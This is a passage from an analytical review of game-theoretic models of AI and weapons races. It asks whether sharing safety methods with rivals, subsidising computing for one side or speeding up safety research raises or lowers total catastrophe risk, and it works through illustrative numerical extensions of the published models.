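The analysis assumes that states reach the least risky equilibrium when there are several. Stafford and colleagues chose this to show that safety improvements can backfire even in the best case. But it also makes the starting point look safer. At an enmity of 0.3 and a full-deployment risk of 25%, two tied states could instead each expect the other to deploy fully. Each would then do better by deploying fully too, because waiting or acting cautiously would mostly just give the rival the first turn. Total risk in that equilibrium starts at about 10%, not 3.7%. An improvement to 15% still raises it to 16%, but that is a much smaller increase. (The paper does not report this calculation.)

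The 3.7% figure is also sensitive to the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.3, the leader barely prefers waiting to a cautious deployment, with expected payoffs of −0.096 and −0.098. At 0.33 it would deploy cautiously, and total risk before the improvement would be 8.1%. The same improvement would then double total risk instead of quadrupling it.

The sudden jumps also occur partly because Stafford and colleagues' model offers so few choices. The safety-performance tradeoff model has no gaps between options, and Modeling Cooperation thinks an outright increase in total risk is unlikely in practice. The tradeoff model seems the better guide where developers can release a system in many small steps. Stafford and colleagues' model seems to fit a decision such as whether to let a weapon fire without human approval better.

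The November 2022 draft by Stafford and colleagues is also marked "Preliminary" and not to be cited or distributed without permission. Its page at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gives an earlier title and names no journal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, still cites the 2022 version, and no later one seems to exist. The paper's numerical examples can be reproduced from the stated rules, which is some reassurance, but there is no sign that it has been peer reviewed.

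### Whether to hold back small improvements

Stafford and colleagues advise scientists that it is sometimes better not to share safety research until it can substantially reduce the risk of powerful weapons. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have refrained from fielding for fear that, without a person in control, the weapons could kill civilians or accidentally escalate a crisis. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough, even though large risks remain. The paper gives policymakers the same warning about sharing safety methods with other governments, but adds that sharing is not always harmful, since very hostile states may already be willing to deploy their most powerful weapons.

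How much safety must improve depends on the race. In the bitter race, if full-deployment risk starts at 35%, it must fall below about 7.5%, a cut of more than three quarters, before total risk is lower than at the start. In the calmer race with a leader and a laggard, no cut is enough.

The other advice is to work on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states use it instead of a more dangerous one. The model can also be used to test this, though Stafford and colleagues do not report these cases. In the bitter race with a full-deployment risk of 30%, both states deploy fully and total risk is 32%. If the risk of a cautious deployment falls from 5% to 1%, the states stop deploying fully and total risk falls to 1.6%. At a full-deployment risk of 25%, the same improvement has no effect, because the cautious version still wins too rarely for states to choose it over the powerful one.

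Even research that makes the cautious version safer can lead to risk compensation. In the calmer race with a full-deployment risk of 25%, halving the cautious version's risk to 2.5% makes the leader deploy it instead of waiting, and total risk rises slightly, from 3.7% to 4.0%. Cutting the cautious version's risk to 1% lowers total risk to 1.6%. But small improvements to the cautious version raise total risk far less here than small improvements to the powerful one.

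One objection to waiting is that it leaves the systems already in use unsafe. The model supports this objection wherever states are already deploying fully. In the bitter race at a full-deployment risk of 25%, withholding a method that would cut that risk to 15% leaves total risk at 26.7% instead of 16.0%. There may also be no later chance to share the method, because the race has only a 2.5% chance of lasting beyond the first period.

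The case for waiting is also weaker than the model alone suggests, because Stafford and colleagues compare whole races in which the risk of a full deployment at a given level of knowledge never changes. Their model doesn't include a scientist who withholds a method and releases a better one later. Their advice assumes that research continues well enough in private, but outside researchers often find faults that a method's inventors missed.

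A real safety method may also work on many systems at once. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), AI safety incidents now affect millions of users worldwide. Most of them are presumably using ordinary products, not autonomous weapons. A testing method that finds faults in such products benefits these users immediately. Keeping it secret to avoid encouraging some future weapon would deny them that benefit, a loss that the model leaves out.

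Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) view sharing more favourably than Stafford and colleagues, with whom they have a co-author in common, Robert Trager. They argue that a state could share techniques that reliably stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval, if sharing lowers global risk and reveals nothing sensitive. They also warn that safety advances might make systems more suitable for deployment, which is how risk compensation begins in Stafford and colleagues' model.

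Their historical example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. This helped only one side, so the two-sided results apply only loosely. But the Soviet Union had already fielded nuclear weapons, so the device could make them safer without anyone first having to be persuaded to deploy them.

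The advice to wait is most plausible in the opposite case, fully autonomous weapons that a government has so far refused to field. Even then, the leader has an alternative to secrecy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

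## When only one side gets the help

Extending Armstrong and colleagues' model to give each side its own cost of safety lets it represent a gift to one side, such as the American designs for permissive action links. This extension is unpublished, and its numbers are illustrative.

### A different cost for each side

Each side knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Each side's score is still c − ks, but k is now k_L for the leader and k_F for the follower. As before, the higher score wins and only the winner can cause a disaster.

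The laggard overtakes if the score it gives up for safety, k_F × s_F, is less than k_L × s_L − Δ. The safest system it can win with therefore has a safety level just under (k_L × s_L − Δ)/k_F, and winning with that system is worth that much to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s_L, where e is enmity. So the laggard will not win with less than (1 − e) times the leader's safety, because it would rather lose. The leader picks the highest safety level that leaves the laggard no better way to win:

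s_L = Δ / (k_L − (1 − e) × k_F).

The leader is fully safe if this value is greater than 1, or if k_L is at most (1 − e) × k_F. When both costs are 1, the formula gives Δ/e, the published result.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5.

| Whose cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | Leader's safety | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 0.40 | 60% |
| The laggard's only | 0.27 | 73% |
| Both sides' | 0.80 | 20% |
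| The leader's only | 1.00 | 0% |

Helping both sides cuts total risk by two thirds, but helping only the laggard raises it. Before any help, the leader's safety is 0.4. The laggard could win only with safety below 0.2, which would be worth less to it than the 0.2 it gets from losing, so it stays behind. Once help halves the laggard's cost of safety, it could beat the same leader with a system almost as safe as the leader's, and winning would be worth twice as much as losing. The leader has to cut its own safety to 0.27 to keep the laggard from trying to win.

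The extra danger comes entirely from the helper's system. The laggard loses the race with or without the help, so its better method never protects anyone. In the earlier example of undersea drones, a leading navy that gave its rival the three-week recertification procedure would lose part of the margin that had let it test its own drones properly.

When only the laggard gets the help, both sides end up worse off. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.27 and the laggard's from 0.20 to 0.13. The laggard would therefore do better to refuse the help, provided the leader could see that it had refused.

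Usually, though, a helper already uses the method it shares. If a leader invents a method and keeps it secret, the race is in the last row of the table, with no risk. Sharing the method moves the race to the row above, with a risk of 20%. That is much safer than before anyone had the method, but more dangerous than if the leader had kept it secret. If a laggard invents the method, sharing it with the leader rather than keeping it secret lowers total risk from 73% to 20% and triples the laggard's own payoff, from 0.13 to 0.40.

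Here, even a little help to the laggard raises total risk. Cutting its cost by a tenth raises the risk from 60% to 64%. Help does more harm when enmity is lower. Halving the laggard's cost raises total risk from 50% to 71% at an enmity of 0.4, but only from 75% to 78% at 0.8. At an enmity of 1, the laggard's cost has no effect, because a laggard that gets nothing from the leader's safe win will take any risk to prevent it. A large lead lets the leader remain fully safe despite the help. With enmity at 0.5 and the laggard's cost halved, a lead of at least 0.75 is enough.

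### A laggard that wins safely

The formula describes one of several equilibria and excludes those that rely on empty threats. In some of those, the leader is even less safe because the laggard threatens to win with a system so dangerous that it would regret winning.

Very large help creates a different kind of equilibrium, in which the laggard wins and is fully safe. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, this becomes possible once full safety takes only 0.3 off the laggard's score. The leader could then win only with a safety level below 0.5, and a fully safe win by the laggard is worth 0.5 to the leader. So the leader lets the laggard win, and total risk is zero.

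The other equilibrium, in which the leader wins with a safety level of 0.24 and total risk is 76%, still exists at the same cost. Both sides prefer the laggard's safe win, which gives the leader a payoff of 0.50 instead of 0.24 and the laggard 1 instead of 0.12. But the leader will stand aside only if it expects the laggard to be careful. If it expects the laggard to cut corners, it cuts corners too, and the model doesn't determine which expectation is more likely.

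Smaller gifts would also work if the leader could bind itself to full safety. Suppose the laggard's cost has only halved. With the leader committed, the laggard would win with full safety as well, and the leader would get 0.50 instead of 0.27. Without a binding commitment, the arrangement would fail because the leader could do better by reducing its safety to just under 0.7, which would let it win and get almost 0.7.

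### When luck also decides the race

The results above assume that the side with the better score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck matters more as decisiveness, m, falls. Giving each side its own cost is again an extension of their model, and they do not report the results below. The gap is still 0.2 and enmity is still 0.5.

| Whose cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | Total risk with no luck | Total risk at m = 50 | Total risk at m = 10 |
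|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 60% | 67% | 51% |
| The laggard's only | 73% | 76% | 40% |
| Both sides' | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| The leader's only | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Helping the leader or helping both sides lowers total risk in every column. Helping only the laggard raises risk in a decisive race but lowers it when luck matters more. In this example, the effect reverses when m is between 14 and 15, where the side with a lead of 0.1 wins about four times in five.

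The leader's own calculation explains the reversal. If it cuts its safety slightly, it is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It stops cutting when

m × k_L × (its chance of losing) × (s_L − (1 − e) × s_F) = 1.

The last bracket is how much the leader gains by winning rather than losing. At m = 10, help for the laggard raises the leader's chance of losing from 31% to 50%, which pushes the leader to take more risk. But the laggard uses much of the help to become safer, raising its safety level from 0.41 to 0.67. Losing to it is now less bad, so the leader's gain from winning falls from 0.32 to 0.20. The two changes almost exactly cancel, so the leader's safety stays at about 0.53. Total risk falls because the laggard now wins half the time, with a much safer system than before.

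At m = 50, the laggard's safety falls slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17, because small differences in score matter so much that it puts more than the whole saving into its score. The leader's safety falls from 0.35 to 0.25. As m grows further, this equilibrium approaches the one given by the formula without luck, which is one reason to take that formula seriously for very decisive races.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, argues that tiny leads do not decide real technology races. A developer may get ahead through more computing power or a better algorithm, and nobody knows in advance which choice will pay off. According to the draft, luck affects total risk in two ways. Laggards win more often, which is dangerous because they tend to be less careful. But cutting corners also improves a competitor's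 chances less, so some competitors become more careful. Making safety cheaper for the laggard weakens the first effect, because a laggard that wins is then less dangerous.

Even when luck helps decide the race (m = 10), sharing the method raises total risk from 2% to 6% if the leader already has it and is fully safe. The laggard's safety rises from 0.60 to 0.78, but its chance of winning rises from 5% to 29%. Total risk increases because there was little left for the method to remove, and the laggard, still less safe than the leader, is now more likely to win.

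### Whether the helper speeds up or relaxes

A helper may react to its rival's speed, its rival's safety, or both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives every lab the same safety methods, so it models only the reaction to speed. In a nearly even race, a lab speeds up or slows down with its rival when the prize, divided by what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, is greater than N × (N − 2), where N is the number of labs. This ratio must exceed 3 with three labs but only zero with two, so in a two-lab race each lab always follows the other. A helper in a two-lab race would therefore speed up if the recipient used the help to go faster, and slow down if the recipient used it to take more time.

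The reaction to a rival's safety is the subject of one part of Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do every kind of human mental work, and a disaster costs both of them the same amount, D. If they are equally careful, D has no effect on who wants to go first, because each suffers the same disaster whoever causes it. But a state that believes its own system is safer has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

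D × (π_self − π_rival).

Here π is the probability that a state's system is safe. This premium grows with the damage a disaster would do, so the state that worries most about its rival's carelessness may be the most eager to race.

Tan does not discuss sharing safety methods, but the formula implies that sharing would shrink the premium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster costs 100, deploying costs 10, and the helper believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it believes the rival's system has a 60% chance, the premium is 20, and the helper would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. If a shared method raises that estimate to 75%, the premium falls to 5, and the helper deploys first only if the prize is worth more than 6.25. At 80%, the premium disappears, and the prize must be worth more than 12.5.

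This does support helping a careless rival, but only if the helper believes the rival has become safer. A government that hands over a testing method and never learns whether its rival uses it has no reason to feel safer. Tan also assumes that the rival will deploy if the helper does not. Even when the premium is zero, the ordinary reward for going first remains.

### Subsidies for one side

Jensen and colleagues model one-sided help with computing power, in which a third party, such as a government or a cloud provider, lowers the price of computing for only one competitor. They mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft's Azure and C3.ai's with Google Cloud as real examples. Cheaper computing is a less targeted form of help than a safety method.

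Each competitor's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all competitors, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and every competitor loses d if there is one. Every competitor also pays for the computing it uses. Any competitor can cause a disaster in the main version of the model, but only the winner can in the other version.

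The equations have no neat solution, so Jensen and colleagues solve them by computer. The program starts with a guess at how each side divides its computing, finds each side's best response to the other, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They check each claim at many combinations of parameters but don't prove it, and they describe the claims as robust observations about the model.

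Much depends on θ, which Jensen and colleagues call the safety elasticity of performance. If performance rises by 1% and safety computing stays the same, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about θ%. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves those odds, and at θ = 2 it cuts them to a quarter. At θ = 0, performance doesn't affect them. A negative θ means that more capable systems are also easier to make safe. The researchers suggest that θ may be low for self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that performs well but isn't safe.

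When identical competitors pay the same price for computing, lowering that price for both makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, where α and β are the exponents for how well safety and performance improve with more computing. If safety and performance improve at the same rate, the threshold is θ = 1.

The effect of a one-sided subsidy depends heavily on its size. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can bring the chance of avoiding a disaster arbitrarily close to 100%. The others can hardly compete, so the recipient no longer needs to worry about performance and can spend its subsidized computing on safety. This works only if disasters harm the recipient and extra performance has no value beyond winning. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous because it intensifies the competition without ending it.

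If only a modest subsidy is available, the third party has to choose whom to help. In one example, one competitor gets twice as much performance from the same computing, and the subsidy halves the recipient's price. When θ is moderately high, helping the more productive competitor is best because it gets further ahead, feels less pressure and can spend more on safety. Helping the weaker competitor makes the race closer and still leaves that competitor with a strong reason to cut corners. When θ is higher still, subsidising nobody is best.

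When θ is low and any competitor can cause a disaster, helping the weaker side is better than helping the stronger. Safety then reduces performance only slightly, so both sides stay careful even in a close race. Subsidizing the stronger side would make the weaker one less careful. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive side is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes almost every plausible case.

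In the model, helping the more safety-conscious side is better only in some cases. Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious competitor as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising that competitor is better if its rival believes safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. It may not be better if their beliefs are closer or if any competitor can cause a disaster.

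They also try defining a safety-conscious competitor as one that loses more from a disaster. Under that definition, subsidising the less safety-conscious side is better for many parameter values. Subsidising the careful side pushes the reckless side to sacrifice safety to keep up, and the careful side may not be able to compensate. Subsidising the reckless side reduces the pressure on it, and the careful side won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

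McKay Jensen's own summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that simply changing the price of computing for one or more competitors is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Jensen prefers discounts for developers who pass a safety audit.

### A safety method in place of a subsidy

Jensen and colleagues' model can also represent one competitor giving the other a safety method, though they do not study this case. The method raises A, the productivity of safety work, for the recipient only. In the earlier example of two identical competitors, where a disaster is no worse than losing, doubling A for both sides cut total risk from 43.8% to 32.9%. Doubling it for just one side cuts the risk to 38.7%.

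The helper hardly reacts, and its own chance of causing a disaster rises only from 25% to 25.5%. The recipient's chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5%. If neither side had changed its spending, total risk would have fallen to 35.7%, so those changes cancel just under two fifths of the help's direct effect.

The result holds in several variations. If a disaster is as bad for each side as winning is good (the equivalent of an enmity of 0.5), one-sided help lowers total risk from 25.4% to 22.9%. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster is again no worse than losing, total risk falls from 25% to 21.4%. If one side gets twice as much performance from its computing, total risk falls from 48% to between 43% and 44%, whichever side receives the method.

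The warning against helping a laggard applies mainly to races in which a small lead decides the winner. When luck matters more, giving one side a better safety method usually lowers total risk in these examples, even if that side is behind. The exception was a race whose leader was already fully safe and almost sure to win. In the example with identical competitors, a helper that already uses the method still has an 18% chance of causing a disaster. Sharing the method lowers total risk from 38.7% to 32.9%, because the recipient's system is the more dangerous of the two beforehand and could cause a disaster even if it lost the race.

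## Whether cheaper safety makes the rival deploy sooner

In most of the models that track timing, a recipient that becomes safer also moves faster, although total risk often falls anyway.

"Sooner" can mean several things. A navy with a quicker recertification procedure may field the same undersea drone a few months earlier. A government may field a more powerful and riskier version than it would otherwise have accepted, the choice Stafford and colleagues model. Or a developer may move computing and staff into capability research, so that all its later systems arrive earlier. One can happen without the others, as when a lab speeds up its research for a year and then holds the finished system back for testing.

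Cheaper safety can either hasten or delay a rival's deployment. If a method does the same testing with fewer engineers or less computing, the rival can put the savings into capability and deploy sooner (the resource-saving effect). But if the method speeds up safety research, each month of delay removes more danger, so waiting becomes more worthwhile (the waiting effect). One method can have both effects. For example, an automated test suite might replace forty engineers and find faults twice as quickly. Most models include only one of the two effects, which explains much of their disagreement.

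### A safety threshold that rises over time

The waiting effect is clearest in Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow capability development so that safety research can catch up. They ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government making them.

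Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds, so a racing firm adds one unit of capability per period. A safety threshold, X, rises at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1. It stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations. The risk depends on D, the distance by which the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or the rate at which a disaster occurs, is

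λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

Here λ₀ is a jump in danger at the threshold, and φ is further danger that grows, or at least never shrinks, as the gap widens. A firm that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_j is its rival's capability and α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises profits for both.

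Fudenberg and Koh study two patterns of play. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, tied firms at the threshold advance at speed g, as fast as safety does, and run no risk. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind always races, and the leader decides when to stop and let it catch up.

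Whether racing, lasting pacing, or both are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold its actual value. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is. Between these two values, both are.

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is what each firm gains when both race instead of pacing. Both advance faster by 1 − g, and each unit of joint progress raises profits at the rate α − β. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, a firm at the threshold prefers to race even if its rival races too. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. By slowing down, the firm gives up the full return on its own progress, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than that return.

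A faster-rising threshold lowers both cutoffs. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, as in the paper's figures, and an invented constant hazard of 0.4 per period.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | pacing |

When safety advances at 0.5, the firms race and add nine units of capability in nine periods, with less than a 3% chance of avoiding a disaster. At 0.9 they pace, and the same progress takes ten periods with no risk, so faster safety progress delays them slightly. But firms already pacing at 0.7 need almost 13 periods, and an increase to 0.9 brings their systems forward by nearly three periods, also with no risk.

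Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain as an equilibrium, but it does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium. When the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race. Safety then stays so close behind the firms that racing adds little danger, which gives them little reason to stop. With their α and β and a discount rate of 3, calculation from their formulas shows that racing is possible up to a slope of about 7.5 when g is 0.5, and up to 4 as g approaches 1, so a slope of 3 never rules it out. If the hazard instead jumps at the threshold, even a tiny excess is dangerous, and fast enough safety progress does eliminate racing.

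Where both equilibria exist, one firm can't bring about pacing by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead considers letting its rival catch up while the rival keeps racing. It would earn 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, so it keeps racing even though the difference is only 1.5%.

### From faster safety progress to a shared method

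Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss sharing, so treating a shared assurance method as faster safety progress is an interpretation. It fits an advance with lasting benefits, such as a tool that speeds up all later safety research. A method that solves a single problem is more like a one-time jump in the threshold. Pacing firms would respond to a jump by speeding up temporarily. If g is 0.5 and the threshold jumps by one unit, they race for two periods without risk and then return to their old pace, and every later system arrives two periods sooner.

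The threshold is also the same for both firms, so the published results concern methods that both sides receive. An unpublished extension can give each firm its own threshold. Suppose the hazard is 0.6 whenever either firm is above its own threshold, and both thresholds rise at 0.5. With the same parameters as before, the two firms can settle into pacing. Suppose help then raises the speed of the recipient's threshold to 0.9 and leaves the helper's at 0.5. If the recipient advances as fast as it safely can, the helper must either fall steadily behind or go above its own threshold. The helper does better by racing, which makes the hazard 0.6 whatever the recipient does, so the recipient races too. If both thresholds had risen at 0.9, both firms could have kept pacing.

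In this extension, the recipient could avoid this by leaving some of the help unused. If it advances no faster than 0.6 and would race if the helper raced, the helper still prefers to pace. The recipient would then earn more and reach each new capability somewhat sooner than it would have without the help, and nobody would be in danger.

Neither version includes the resource-saving effect. Safety advances without anyone paying for it, and capability has no direct cost, so the firms have no safety budget to divert. Both versions also assume that the threshold is common knowledge and that anything below it is perfectly safe. A real developer would be unsure where the threshold was, and a new testing method might make it overconfident in its estimate.

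### Capabilities hidden until deployment

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the rival cannot see the capability, and it creates neither profit nor risk. A firm that breaks a pattern of mutual pacing can therefore race unnoticed for that long. When the rival sees the first sign and starts racing too, the firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which the rival can no longer close.

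Pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it is an equilibrium at every lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. If the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs and the hazard never exceeds the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only when the lag is short enough.

Faster safety progress makes longer lags tolerable, because a firm gains less from racing in secret when its rival can legitimately advance almost as fast. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the other parameters unchanged, the paper's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of 0.27 periods when g is 0.5 and 0.83 periods when g is 0.6. When g is 0.65, the hazard is above the upper cutoff, so any lag is tolerable. The paper does not report these cases.

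Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An assurance method that lets outsiders examine unreleased models might therefore support pacing both by speeding up safety research and by shortening the time a firm can race unseen. A method that a company uses with no outsider watching would only speed up safety research.

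### What a month of delay is worth

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay perfectly safe by keeping to the threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that can reduce the danger by delaying but never eliminate it, so each lab decides how much delay to accept. The model covers the period between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the labs race, and would last 69 months under the common speed rule that is best for the labs as a group.

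The paper explains the difference by how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, the month must remove 0.25% of cumulative hazard, just enough to offset the loss from receiving the rewards a month later. A racing lab requires 8.3%. Part of the increase comes from the hazard externality. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it requires three times as large a reduction, or 0.75%. The other 7.5 percentage points come from the contest motive, because a lab that arrives a month earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the commercial prize, even though the prize gets no bigger.

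Better safety methods change how much danger a month of delay removes, but they don't remove the contest motive or the hazard externality. The table shows what happens when safety research becomes more or less productive at every lab, while each lab still devotes 5% of its computing to safety. The paper gives the risks, and the arrival dates it omits are calculated from its formula.

| Productivity of safety research | Arrival, racing labs | Risk, racing labs | Arrival, common rule | Risk, common rule |
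|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14.6 months | 89% | over 80 months | 7.4% |
| 1 (baseline) | 18.0 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 16.9 months | 66% | 58 months | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 15.6 months | 59% | 50 months | 4.3% |
| 2 | 14.6 months | 44% | 40 months | 3.5% |

Raising the productivity of safety research from 0.75 times the baseline to the baseline delays the racing labs by more than three months. Each improvement after that makes them arrive sooner. More productive research gives the labs a reason to wait, because each month removes a larger share of the danger ahead, but that reason eventually weakens because there is less danger left to remove. At twice the baseline, the labs arrive at the same time as at 0.75 times the baseline, with half the risk.

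Labs under the common rule speed up too, so a rival's earlier deployment after receiving safety methods is poor evidence that sharing them backfired. A careful developer may also deploy earlier.

The labs in these cases speed up research with computing taken from serving customers, which earns them nothing in the model. None of it comes from savings on safety, because the safety share is fixed. Real labs need revenue from customers, so the model probably overstates how readily they would speed up. But it also leaves out the resource-saving effect, which would speed them up more.

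Another of the paper's experiments forces every lab to spend more on safety. When the safety share rises from 5% to 25% of computing, the labs put everything else into capability research, which rises from 50% to 75%. They finish in a little under 16 months, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%. If they had kept research at 50%, the risk would have been roughly 46%, judging by the paper's other results. With the same safety share and a common speed rule, the risk would be 4.1%. Risk compensation accounts for some of the remaining 53.6% risk, but most of it would exist even if the labs had kept racing at their old speed.

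The paper applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls, outside audits and regular meetings on safety standards, but does not limit how fast they develop. In the model, such measures can lower risk but cannot slow the race.

The 75% baseline risk behind these illustrative figures comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the author chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research. If the baseline risk is 25% instead, the contest explains 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. Both percentages are averages over the two possible orders of removing the contest and the externality. Below a baseline of about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

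### When every firm has more to spend

The resource-saving effect is easier to study in a model where firms divide a limited budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Firms expect to gain from AGI when the number is below that level, and expect to lose but race anyway when it is above.

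UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, reports Dziuda's explanation for why firms would join a race they expect to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The school also reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can put more into safety while also developing faster.

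A model invented for illustration, simpler than the real one, shows why the effect might change sign. Each firm spends a share of its resources on speed, and the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe equals that share. The rate at which it reaches AGI is proportional to the amount it spends on speed. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone. Firms discount later payoffs. The example compares two levels of resources. At the first, a firm spending everything on speed would have an arrival rate equal to the discount rate. At the second, every firm has ten times as much.

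With two firms, the chance of catastrophe falls from 23.9% to 21.4%, even though AGI arrives about nine times as fast. With three firms the chance stays at 25%, and with five it rises from 26.7% to 28.2%.

The two firms expect to gain from AGI. When resources are scarce, they face a long wait for it, so they skimp on safety to get it sooner. More resources shorten the wait anyway, which leaves them less reason to skimp. The five firms expect to lose from AGI, so they welcome a long wait and have a reason to hold back. More resources shorten that wait, and each firm then cares mainly about whether it or a rival gets there first.

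In this small model, the critical number of firms is 2 + 1/d, where d is the size of the loss from a catastrophe divided by the gain from winning. If a catastrophe is half as bad as winning is good, the critical number is 4. If it is ten times as bad, the critical number is 2.1, and extra resources make a race of three or more firms riskier. A race between two sides is always below the critical number, which is reassuring for a helper with a single rival, but this result may not hold in a more detailed model.

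A safety method that saves money or computing gives its users something like extra resources. Unlike a cash grant, it also reduces the money or computing needed for each further unit of safety, so the result for resources is probably too pessimistic about safety methods. That result also covers only resources that every firm receives. When only one side saves, the effects on its rival described earlier also apply.

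### The prize that makes a state go first

Tan looks at timing from the other end and asks how valuable the prize must be before a state deploys to stop its rival from going first. When both states are equally careful, this threshold is

I / ((1 − 2S) × π),

where I is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that the system is safe, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second. The cost of a disaster drops out, as it did earlier for equally careful states. Better safety raises π and lowers the threshold, so in a race to be first, both states become willing to deploy for a smaller prize.

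That doesn't make the improvement harmful. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With the same invented costs as before, a disaster costs 100, deploying costs 10, and the loser gets nothing. When π is 80%, the region covers prizes between 12.5 and 37.5. At 90%, it shrinks to between 11.1 and 22.2. States become willing to deploy first for slightly smaller prizes, but deploying also becomes worthwhile at much smaller prizes.

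Tan's thresholds are values of the prize. To convert them into dates, suppose that the prize starts equal to the cost of deploying and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and that π rises with years of safety research, τ, according to Tan's formula π = 1 − e^(−λτ). Here λ is the speed of learning about safety, not the hazard. If λ is 0.2, the states deploy after 3.5 years with a 50% chance of safety. If a method shared with both doubles λ, they deploy sooner, after 2.4 years, and with a higher chance of safety, 62%.

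When help goes to one side, the recipient's threshold falls further. As the more dangerous side, it had a reason to hold back, because letting the safer helper deploy first protects the recipient too. With the same costs, if the helper's system is 80% likely to be safe and the recipient's is 60% likely, the recipient deploys first only if the prize is worth at least 50. If help raises the recipient's chance of being safe to 75%, the threshold drops to 20, and at 80% it drops to 12.5. These figures, which are not Tan's, come from applying the saviour-premium formula to the recipient.

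The helper may also have less time to test. If it knew that the recipient would hold back until the prize was worth 50, it could keep testing almost until then, but after helping it would have to deploy before the prize reached 20. Tan describes a similar breathing space when reliable monitoring shows that a rival is still far from being able to deploy. But if monitoring later shows the laggard that the leader is nearly ready, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

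Tan's remedy for that last-minute rush is to share the prize. If the second state gets a quarter of it, the threshold for two equally careful states doubles, for example from 12.5 to 25 when both systems are 80% likely to be safe. A helper worried that its safety methods will make the rival deploy sooner could therefore offer them with a share of the prize, and ask for the same in return.

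## Laggards who gamble, and whether to aim help at them

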